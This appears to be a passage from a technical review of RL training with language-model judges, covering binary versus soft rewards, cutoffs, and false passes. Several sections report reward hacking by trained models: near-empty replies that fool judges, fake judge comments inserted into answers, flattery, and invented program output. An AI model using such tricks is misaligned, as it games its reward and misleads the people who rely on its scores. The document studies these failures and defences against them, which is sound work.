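These slopes apply to very large groups. With eight responses per prompt and a pass rate of 2%, most groups contain no pass, and Davis and Recht's exact formulas give slopes of about 2.6 for GRPO and 7.5 for rejection sampling.

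All three functions increase with p, so the algorithms have the same optimum on any single prompt. A policy flexible enough to maximise any one of the functions would pass every time on every prompt. Davis and Recht compare choosing among the functions to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, and see no reason to prefer any of the three to the pass rate itself.

With many prompts and a limited model, the choice can still matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced MaxRL, which approximates the gradient of log p, and tested it on tasks with exact checkers. In an experiment with small models learning to solve mazes, MaxRL with four attempts per maze beat RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE, with 128 attempts. In mathematics, two Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL matched or beat their GRPO-trained counterparts on single attempts. With many attempts per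 problem, they beat both the GRPO-trained models and the starting models in seven of eight settings. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a model to write formally verified programs and saw no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but the comparison came from exploratory runs without proper controls.

As with ODRPO, the extra weight on rare passes applies to passes that the judge awards by mistake. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of the responses to an unsolvable problem, GRPO with large groups gives a rise in that rate 3.6 times as much weight as an equal rise on a prompt with a 50% pass rate. An algorithm that maximizes log p, where p is the pass rate, gives it 25 times as much.

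Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that GRPO raises the pass rate under idealised conditions. The proof leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of each step. It also assumes that in every round the policy reaches the exact optimum for the current advantages and the KL penalty. If the pass rate was p in the previous round, the new odds of passing are

starting odds · exp( 1 / (β·√(p(1 − p) + ε)) ),

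where ε is the usual small constant in the denominator. The exponent is always positive, so the odds always end up above those of the starting model. With β = 1 and a starting pass rate of 20%, the pass rate jumps to 75% in the first round and eventually settles at 68%. With β = 0.1, it goes to almost 100%.

Real training was much slower. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with β = 0.1. After one pass over the data, the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. Problems that the starting model never solved barely improved, as the theory predicts. The proof relies only on rewards being 0 or 1, so it also applies to a judge that passes bad answers, provided that the starting model sometimes produces such answers.

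### Sampled and thresholded verdicts

A judge can arrive at a yes/no verdict in two ways, and they have different effects on training. A *thresholded* verdict is 1 whenever the judge's score reaches a cutoff, so the same response always gets the same reward. A *sampled* verdict is a random draw. If the judge answers "yes" to response y with probability q(y), the average reward for that response is q(y), and the average over the policy's responses is

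E[verdict] = E[q(y)].

This is also the average reward when q(y) itself is the reward, so sampling recovers the fine-grained score on average, despite the yes/no format.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a yes/no verdict as a one-bit version of the judge's probability that produces many ties and keeps little of the ranking information. This is true of a single verdict, but a training run averages over many thousands. The two answers from the first section had "yes" probabilities of 0.97 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, both always pass, so training favors neither. If verdicts are instead sampled from these probabilities, the first answer passes 97% of the time and the second 55%, so their average rewards differ by 0.42.

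The judge's sampling temperature determines which case applies. Lowering it makes the more likely verdict even more likely. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap between the two answers shrinks to 0.12. At zero, the judge always gives its most likely verdict, so the gap disappears. A judge that reasons in writing first may seem certain at the end of each reading but reach different verdicts on different readings. In that case, q is the share of readings that end in a pass.

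Sampling verdicts limits how much GRPO enlarges small gaps. Suppose half the responses in a large group have a "yes" probability of 0.92 and the other half 0.90. If the probabilities themselves are the rewards, normalisation turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. If the rewards are sampled verdicts instead, their standard deviation is about 0.29, so the average advantages of the two halves differ by only 0.07.

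Su and colleagues compared sampled verdicts (the binary reward) with the judge's probabilities (the soft reward). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on exam questions with written reference answers, using three algorithms and two judges. One judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its verdicts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the binary reward and then for the soft reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.4% in mathematics and 15.0% on the multi-subject questions.

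| Algorithm | Judge | Mathematics | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 62.7 / 62.3 | 26.6 / 30.3 |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 62.5 / 62.2 | 27.3 / 31.2 |
| RLOO | 72B | 61.6 / 62.4 | 28.4 / 30.6 |
| RLOO | 7B | 63.0 / 62.9 | 28.1 / 30.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 61.6 / 61.2 | 30.3 / 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 62.0 / 61.3 | 29.1 / 29.0 |

In mathematics, the form of the reward hardly mattered. Su and colleagues think this is because it is easy to check whether two answers match, so the judge's probabilities would have been close to 0 or 1 anyway. On the multi-subject questions, soft rewards did 1.9 to 3.9 points better with REINFORCE and RLOO, but no better with REINFORCE++.

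Su and colleagues attribute the soft reward's advantage to its more cautious scores in ambiguous cases. Lower noise could also explain it, because a sampled verdict has the same average as its probability but varies more. The evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was also one of the two judges used in training and had taught the other. It agreed closely with GPT-4o, but some of the measured gains may still come from errors it made in both training and evaluation.

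A finer score can train a worse model. Su and colleagues also used simple rules instead of a judge. The binary rule checked whether the response contained the reference answer, and the soft rule measured how many words the two shared. With REINFORCE, mathematics accuracy was 41.7% under the soft rule, below the untrained model, and 57.2% under the binary rule. But the binary rule failed in longer training with RLOO. Mathematics accuracy fell from 63.1% with 60,000 training examples to 51.7% with 100,000, and multi-subject accuracy fell from 26.2% with 20,000 examples to 16.9% with 100,000. With binary verdicts from the 7B judge, both kept improving overall. The policy may have learned to satisfy the binary rule without answering correctly, though the reported accuracies aren't enough to establish this.

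The advantage of 0–10 ratings over true/false verdicts also depended on the judge. Zhang and colleagues found it with GPT-OSS-20B, but ratings did better in only three of their eight comparisons with other judges.

### A small trick near the cutoff

This model of the argument uses invented numbers. Suppose the scores of a policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed, with their mean at the cutoff and standard deviation σ. A stylistic trick adds 0.2σ to any response's score without improving the response, and few responses use it at first.

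Without the trick, 50% of responses pass. With it, responses that would have fallen short by up to 0.2σ also pass, which raises the pass rate to 57.9%. About one response in 13 therefore gains a full point, and the rest gain nothing because they would have passed or failed anyway. Under raw scores, the trick's normalised advantage is 0.2σ/σ, or 0.20. Under pass/fail, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, so the advantage is 0.079/0.5, or about 0.16. Pass/fail is the coarsest possible reward, but it removes only about a fifth of the incentive.

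Pass/fail verdicts are noisier than scores, but the noise averages out over training. Suppose half of the 512 responses in a batch use the trick. The difference between the two halves' pass rates has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so one batch gives only weak evidence of the true difference of 7.9 points. Over 100 such batches, the standard error falls to 0.44 points, which makes the difference easy to detect.

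The trick gives a smaller advantage under a pass/fail reward when most responses score well above or below the cutoff. Under raw scores, the advantage would be 0.20 in every row of the table. The last column shows how often eight responses without the trick would all receive the same reward.

| Average score | Pass rate without trick | Pass rate with trick | Trick's normalised advantage | Uniform groups |
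|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ below cutoff | 2.3% | 3.6% | 0.09 | 83% |
| 1σ below | 15.9% | 21.2% | 0.15 | 25% |
| At the cutoff | 50.0% | 57.9% | 0.16 | 0.8% |
| 1σ above | 84.1% | 88.5% | 0.12 | 25% |
| 2σ above | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.06 | 83% |
| 3σ above | 99.87% | 99.93% | 0.02 | 99% |

A real improvement of 0.2σ would produce the same numbers. A pass/fail reward keeps most of the incentive for both near the cutoff and almost none far above it.

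This creates a conflict for developers who want efficient training. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small network to pick the problems on which the policy's rewards vary most, which for pass/fail rewards are those with pass rates near 50%. On a large set of mathematics problems, five models trained this way reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps. Their checker was exact, but with a biased judge, the same selection would favor the prompts where a stylistic trick raises the reward most. A cutoff that rises with the policy's scores, such as the median score of each batch, has a similar drawback because it keeps the policy near the cutoff throughout training.

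A fixed cutoff protects against tricks that raise the score once the policy is well past the cutoff. Suppose eight responses to a prompt all have a quality of 8.0, and four of them use a trick that adds 0.02 points to their score. With raw scores, GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. With pass/fail and a pass mark of 7, all eight get a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the trick isn't reinforced.

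Matrenok and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training with a KL penalty. If the starting model always passes on a prompt, the best policy for that prompt is the starting model, because any change would incur the penalty without raising the reward. The same holds if the starting model never passes, since no policy at a finite KL divergence from it could pass either.

### What pass/fail removes

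According to the KL formula from the first section, a pass/fail reward keeps passing responses in their starting proportions, while gaps in a fine-grained score change the odds exponentially. With β = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response against the other by exp(5), or about 148. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001 makes one of two initially equally likely responses 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

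*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates the pass/fail case with five possible outputs. The starting model produces them with probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three pass. As β approaches zero, the best policy's probabilities approach 20%, 44% and 36% for the passing outputs and zero for the others. Dymetman calls this the *filtered model*, because it equals the starting model with all failing outputs removed. If a fine-grained judge instead scored the first output 0.05 higher than the other two passing outputs, and the failing ones far lower, the first output's probability would rise from 10% to 97% at β = 0.01.

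The filtered model also limits how far the ideal policy drifts from the starting model, no matter how small β is. The filtered model's KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/p), where p is the starting pass rate. This is 0.69 for a pass rate of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. Under a fine-grained score without ties, lowering β moves the ideal policy towards a single response. If the starting model writes that response once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, the divergence approaches 115.

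Even with GRPO's normalisation, a pass/fail reward leaves the relative odds among passing responses as they were in the starting model. This is because Mroueh's formula for the policy after each round applies one factor to all passing responses and another to all failing ones. The reward therefore gives no incentive to make an excellent passing response more common than a barely acceptable one, a drawback that a later section examines.

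The odds stay the same only if each response's verdict is fixed. If the judge samples its verdicts, a response's average reward is its probability of passing, and the KL formula applies to that probability. If two responses pass with probabilities 0.95 and 0.90 and β = 0.01, the best policy again multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 148, even though the training algorithm receives only zeros and ones.

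The result also assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of every response separately. In the model with the 0.2σ trick, suppose 5% of the starting model's responses use it. The filtered model would use it in 5.7% of its responses, because responses with the trick pass only slightly more often than the others. But to match the filtered model, a policy would have to avoid exactly the responses the judge will fail, which is much harder than learning to use the trick more often. If training could change only how often the policy uses the trick, the average reward would be 0.579 with it and 0.5 without it, and the best policy would use it in 10% of responses with β = 0.1 and in 99% with β = 0.01. A real policy probably falls somewhere between these two cases, so preserved odds among individual responses don't guarantee that a style stays as rare as it was.

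Without a KL penalty, even the ideal case gives no such protection because, as Dymetman points out, every policy that always passes gets the same average reward, whether it produces one response or thousands. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes and that the KL penalty only counteracts this. This can happen in a simple softmax policy with one parameter per response, where the gradient of the pass rate p with respect to a passing response's parameter is that response's probability times (1 − p). Training therefore makes a common passing response even more likely relative to a rare one, although both earn a reward of 1.

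Collapse can also occur with a penalty. Dymetman built a small model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on the sequence 0, 0, 0 alone, although the other eight passing sequences earned the same reward.

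## When the judge passes bad answers

Coarse grades can't help when the judge's error is large enough to put a bad response above the cutoff. Such a *false pass* earns the same reward as an excellent answer, so training makes false passes more common. If one trick produces them on many prompts, the policy may stop doing the task at all.

### How a rare trick spreads

Suppose a policy gives a stock phrase instead of a solution once in every 1,000 responses, and the judge always passes it. If each prompt gets a group of eight responses, the phrase appears in about 0.8% of groups (1 − 0.999⁸). A training step with 128 prompts has 1,024 responses, so the phrase appears about once per step.

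When the other seven responses fail, GRPO gives the phrase an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The phrase's advantage is smaller when honest answers also pass, averaging 0.93 if each of the other seven passes half the time and 0.23 if each passes 90% of the time. Training therefore reinforces the trick most strongly on prompts that the policy can't yet solve. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit learned on hard prompts can carry over to easy ones.

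The trick spreads slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose honest answers never pass, and training changes only how often the policy uses the trick. When the trick becomes twice as common, about twice as many groups contain it, so the percentage increase in its odds at each step also roughly doubles. With GRPO and a constant step size, the trick takes about as long to go from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers as it does to go from 0.2% to 50%. The average reward barely changes during the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

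A KL penalty may not prevent this. If only the trick passes on a prompt, the best policy under the KL formula with β = 0.1 uses the trick in 96% of responses, even if the starting model used it in 0.1%.

### Why false passes do more harm than false fails

A judge can also reject a good response, which is a *false fail*. If both kinds of error are random, they weaken the reward equally. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the average reward gap between good and bad responses as 1 − b − c, where b is the share of bad responses the judge passes and c is the share of good ones it fails.

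Random errors mostly slow learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks and reversed all the test results in a random 20% of groups. The final score was within one percentage point of the score without errors, although the uncertainty was larger than one point. Reversing a group's results also reverses the sign of its advantages, so the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its size. The groups were redrawn each time, so the policy couldn't learn to cause the errors.

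If a judge passes a certain kind of bad answer, the policy earns reward for such answers and produces more of them. If the judge instead fails good answers in one format, the errors become rarer, because the policy earns more reward with another format and switches to it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in an exact checker for sums with decimals. The table shows how often the trained models gave the correct answer on one attempt. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B 16.2%.

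| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of correct answers fail at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Correct answers fail if they contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers fail if they lack that mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Wrong answers pass if they are within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
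| Any answer with the word "Certainly" passes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any answer with the word "python" passes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the judge passed near misses, almost every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. Nearly all groups then had uniform rewards, and learning stalled. Models rewarded for the planted word "Certainly" put it in front of reasoning that was still mostly correct. Models rewarded for the other planted word, "python", wrote something like a Python program and made up its output, so they lost the ability to do the sums.

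The policies could work around even very frequent false fails. In another run, the checker failed every correct answer written in English, so at the start it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. But two of the three kinds of false fail in the table lowered OLMo's score by about 9 and 13 points, and random false fails hurt it more than random false passes did. If a judge fails every good answer to some type of question, the policy also has nothing to learn from on that type.

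Language-model judges often pass wrong answers, which is more dangerous than failing correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark in which a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language-model judge failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones.

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance when Qwen3 models checked their own solutions to olympiad problems for errors. About 96% to 97% of the solutions the models rejected were wrong, but so were about 45% of those they accepted. The researchers therefore trained only on rejections, making rejected responses less probable without directly reinforcing accepted ones. Their method skips groups in which every response fails.

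The 4-billion-parameter model solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts across five benchmarks of code, logic and mathematics, compared with 48.9% after GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 52.1%, compared with 48.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks checked by programs. On the olympiad problems, the only ones judged by a language model, the smaller model scored 0.9 points higher than with GRPO and the larger one 0.5 points lower. The method never directly lowers the probability of a false pass, so an exploit could still gain some of the probability that rejected answers lose.

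### Reaching an exploit step by step or all at once

In an earlier example, a wrong answer passed only if it was long, confident in tone and flattering, while raw scores rewarded each feature separately. If each feature appears independently in 5% of responses, a batch of 1,024 has about 51 responses with each one but usually none with all three.

The table shows how often a policy would produce such a combination by chance, assuming the features occur independently and training runs for 500 steps of 1,024 responses each.

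| Features needed to pass | Frequency of the full combination | Expected number in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1,280 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 64 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 0.16 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 million | 0.008 |

Pass/fail therefore protects well against exploits that need five or six unusual features at once, provided that every partial version fails. It offers little protection against exploits that need only two or three, because the policy will soon produce that combination by chance. Features also tend to occur together, which makes the full combination more common. For example, a long answer may well be a confident one too.

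A noisy judge weakens the protection further. Suppose it passes 1% of plain wrong answers and 2% of those with one of the features. Over 100 steps, about 5,120 responses have that feature and about 102 of them pass, twice as many as would pass without it. As the previous section explained, training can pick up such a difference, so the feature becomes more common, and so does the full combination.

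Even when a model can find a trick that fools the judge, the trick may not spread if answers without it get higher rewards. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the "python" trick did much less damage when it worked only 80% of the time, and at 50% the models didn't exploit it. A likely reason is that correct answers always passed and the models were learning to produce them more than half the time. Some less common phrases that appeared in worse answers also became rarer as the policy improved. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it.

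### A collapse into near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge with an error that was very easy to exploit. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four responses to each. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no, which became a reward of 1 or 0.

During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy gave the same near-empty reply 94% of the time, and most of its other replies also contained no solution. The judge passed about 90% of them.

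Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such replies, all generic phrases or single symbols, to various judges on five sets of questions. They also retrained two judges to resist these replies, using 160,000 examples with yes/no labels plus 20,000 labeled "no" in which the response was only the opening sentence of a solution. The ten test replies were not among these examples.

| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
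|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on all 180,000 examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on all 180,000 examples | 0.8% | 5.4% |

For the 7B model, most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge, and the extra examples removed most of the remaining errors. The retrained 7B judge agreed with people's verdicts as closely as GPT-4o did. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the retrained judges only on fixed responses. A policy in training generates far more than ten replies and might find others that pass.

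Larger judges weren't always safer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a capable judge sometimes solves the question itself and compares the reference with its own solution instead of with the response. In support of this idea, the 72B judge's average false-pass rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero when its prompt left out the question, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. Asking for written reasoning and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the 72B judge's rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B judge's to 40.4%.

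Training with a weak judge doesn't always end in collapse. Su and colleagues (see the previous section) used the same 72B judge and a policy of the same size, and accuracy rose. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment with a yes/no judge, in which ten runs on mathematics problems differed only in their random seeds. Five of them collapsed, mostly into empty responses. This would make sense if the outcome depends partly on when the policy first samples a response that fools the judge.

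### False passes that didn't spread

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the policy received many false passes but didn't learn to produce more of them. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short programming tasks. A program passed if it met the task's original tests, usually about three. In a second set of runs, the reward came from about a hundred additional tests per task.

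During training with the original tests, about 15% of the programs that passed them failed the additional ones, and this share stayed almost the same over 400 steps. It also didn't grow in two other small models or when training continued to 800 steps. On new tasks, the models trained with the original tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse than those trained with the stronger tests. The measured share of false passes overstates how many programs were bad, because a check of every false pass found that only about half were clearly wrong. The rest mostly came from faults in the additional tests and similar problems.

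Some updates favored wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so only programs that failed the additional tests got positive advantages. In groups with both true and false passes, all passes got the same advantage, so the update didn't favor true passes over false ones.

The false passes didn't spread, probably because they had no trick in common. A judge can pass a near-empty reply to almost any question, while a program with a particular bug passes only where the tests miss that bug. In the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 clearly wrong programs were different. Zhang also found that the untrained models made the same kinds of mistake. The result covers only small models and short runs, so larger models might still learn to look for weak tests.

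### Training against a critic

A Google DeepMind team found a more general weakness in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged and could not see the correct answers. It judged eight times whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favorable votes, so it had nine possible values instead of two.

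In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge assessed it alone. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The policy began to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its responses contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

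In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. If the solution received a share r of the votes, the critic's reward was 1 − r. The table shows the highest accuracy on new problems.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more because a developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run. But some of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

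Another experiment helps explain why the policy could exploit the judge so widely. When the team cut the training data to a fifth, the reward on new problems fell more in training with correct answers than in training with the judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the ability to convince or fool a judge carries over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does, perhaps because the judge makes the same errors on many questions.

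When the judge instead chose between two solutions, giving the preferred one a reward of 1 and the other 0, the policy exploited this reward faster than the baseline reward. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy they trained on a judge's verdicts without a critic learned to exploit the judge. They suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something in training counteracts it.

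The critic also learned to exploit the judge, using bold type, capital letters and claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In early tests without a length limit, it won on almost every prompt and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The team prevented this by requiring critiques to be 50 to 150 words long, which may be too short to explain a subtle mistake.

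## What is lost when scores are made coarse

Coarse rewards discard useful information even when the judge makes no serious mistakes. Pass/fail scoring gives an excellent answer the same reward as an adequate one, and a near miss the same reward as nonsense. How much this slows training depends mainly on where the cutoff lies relative to the quality of the policy's current responses.

### How much information a pass mark keeps

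Suppose the scores of a policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a small change in the policy raises every score by δ. With raw scores, the average rises by δ while individual responses vary by σ, so the squared ratio of signal to noise is (δ/σ)² per response. Now put a pass mark z standard deviations from the average. The pass rate rises by about φ(z)·δ/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and a single verdict has variance Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)), where Φ is the area under the curve up to z. Dividing the squared ratio for verdicts by the one for raw scores gives the share of the information that pass/fail keeps:

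φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))].

| Distance of pass mark below the average score | Pass rate | Information kept | Verdicts needed to match 100 raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1σ | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| 2σ | 97.7% | 13% | 763 |
| 3σ | 99.87% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

The figures are the same for a pass mark equally far above the average. They also match the earlier example, in which the advantage of a trick worth 0.2σ fell from 0.20 to 0.16 at the cutoff, since (0.16/0.20)² is 0.64.

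Converting scores to pass/fail weakens the training signal by nearly the same proportion whether small rises in score come from better answers or from a bias in the judge. If better reasoning raises scores by 0.2σ and flattery raises them by 0.1σ, raw scores reward the reasoning twice as strongly as the flattery, and for shifts this small, pass/fail very nearly keeps that ratio. The effect is closer to training on fewer responses than to training with a better judge.

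A pass mark improves the ratio when it falls between clusters of good and bad answers, as the section on merging scores explained. A median split also detects a shift more efficiently than the average of the raw scores if the scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. It needs only half as many responses, because extreme scores make the average unreliable.

Adding a few more grades recovers most of the lost information. With the best cutoffs, three grades keep 81% of the information about a small shift in a normally distributed score, four keep 88% and five keep 92%. Extra grades help most once the policy's scores have moved away from the original cutoff. When the average score is two standard deviations above the pass mark, adding a second cutoff at that average raises the share of information kept from 13% to 70%. It also restores the incentive to use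 stylistic tricks, which had almost disappeared at that distance.

### Where to put the cutoff

Moving a cutoff trades one kind of error for another. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) measured this with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. Three language models each answered 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, and the researchers turned the reward model's scores for the 750 responses into pass/fail verdicts at four cutoffs.

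| Cutoff | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 45.3 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 50.7 |
| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 49.9 |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 44.3 |

The last column is the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers. It is almost the same at cutoffs of 3 and 5, but the stricter cutoff of 5 gives fewer false passes and more false fails. Overall accuracy is slightly higher at 3 (75.6% against 74.9%), but 5 looks safer because a policy can learn to produce false passes.

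A cutoff can also be too strict for a policy to learn from. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO to infer a user's taste in films by asking which of two films the user preferred. The user's taste was a hidden list of weights. The model earned a reward of 1 if the cosine similarity between its guess and the true weights exceeded a cutoff, and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates after training with standard PPO and with a variant that ends conversations once they stop making progress.

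| Cutoff | Standard PPO | PPO with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.3% | 63.0% |
| 0.88 | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| 0.95 | 4.3% | 3.7% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that a cutoff of 0.95 makes rewards too rare for PPO to learn well, while a very low one rewards almost every guess and so doesn't single out the good ones. The fall from 55.3% to 4.3% probably overstates the damage, because the test appears to use the same cutoff as the reward, and an equally good policy would succeed less often under a stricter test. The second column is better evidence. Early stopping added 4 to 8 points at the three lower cutoffs but nothing at 0.95, as one would expect if successes were too rare to learn from.

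This score measured similarity to a known answer, so the experiment shows the harm from a badly placed cutoff without any error by a judge. A developer using a learned judge faces both judge error and the problem of placing the cutoff. The cutoff that best separates good answers from bad ones may be one that the policy almost never reaches or almost always passes.

### Groups in which every response ties

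Under GRPO, pass/fail scoring also loses information from a whole group of responses when they all get the same score. If a policy passes on a prompt with probability p, the probability that n responses all pass or all fail is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |
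| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

A prompt with a pass rate of 99% or 1% yields a usable group of eight, with both passes and failures, only about once in 13 attempts. An average over prompts can hide this problem. If half the prompts have a 99% pass rate and the other half 1%, the overall pass rate is 50%, but 92% of the groups are all passes or all failures.

More generally, the variance of the rewards limits how fast a policy can learn. The average of ∇ log π over a policy's own responses is zero, so subtracting the mean reward doesn't change the policy gradient. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

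length of ∇J ≤ (standard deviation of the rewards) × √(average squared length of ∇ log π).

For a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 at a 50% pass rate to 0.1 at 99%. The resulting limit on the gradient doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. A perfectly accurate judge produces a very small gradient if it scores every response between 0.99 and 1, and a less accurate judge with widely spread scores can train the model faster.

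Suppose one judge always ranks two responses correctly but scores them only 0.01 apart, while another ranks them correctly 80% of the time and scores them a full point apart. Without normalization, the first judge favors the better response by 0.01 on average, and the second by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes every gap the same size when there are two responses per group, so the model now learns faster from the first judge. After the division, what matters is whether the responses differ in reward at all and how much of the difference reflects quality.

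Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested ways of restoring differences in reward when every response passes. They collected about 4,300 mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in eight out of eight attempts, and trained two Qwen3 models only on these. In some runs they added a fine-grained score to the exact pass/fail reward, and in others they changed the groups. The table shows the average over eight tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

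| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Plus a reward model's score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Plus a judge's score for sound reasoning | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Plus a judge's score for originality within the group | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Two imaginary failures included when calculating advantages | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Two correct solutions replaced by deliberately wrong ones | 31.5 | 41.2 |

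Ordinary GRPO still helped, perhaps because some problems were harder than they looked. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 43% chance of solving it eight times in a row, but it will still fail occasionally during training.

Using the reward model's score raised both models' averages, but not their results on every test. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 32.0% to 36.5% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but fell from 27.4% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. Using the judge's originality score lowered both averages. The imaginary failures raised the reward variance but gave every correct solution the same positive advantage. They made little difference to the smaller model and clearly harmed the larger one.

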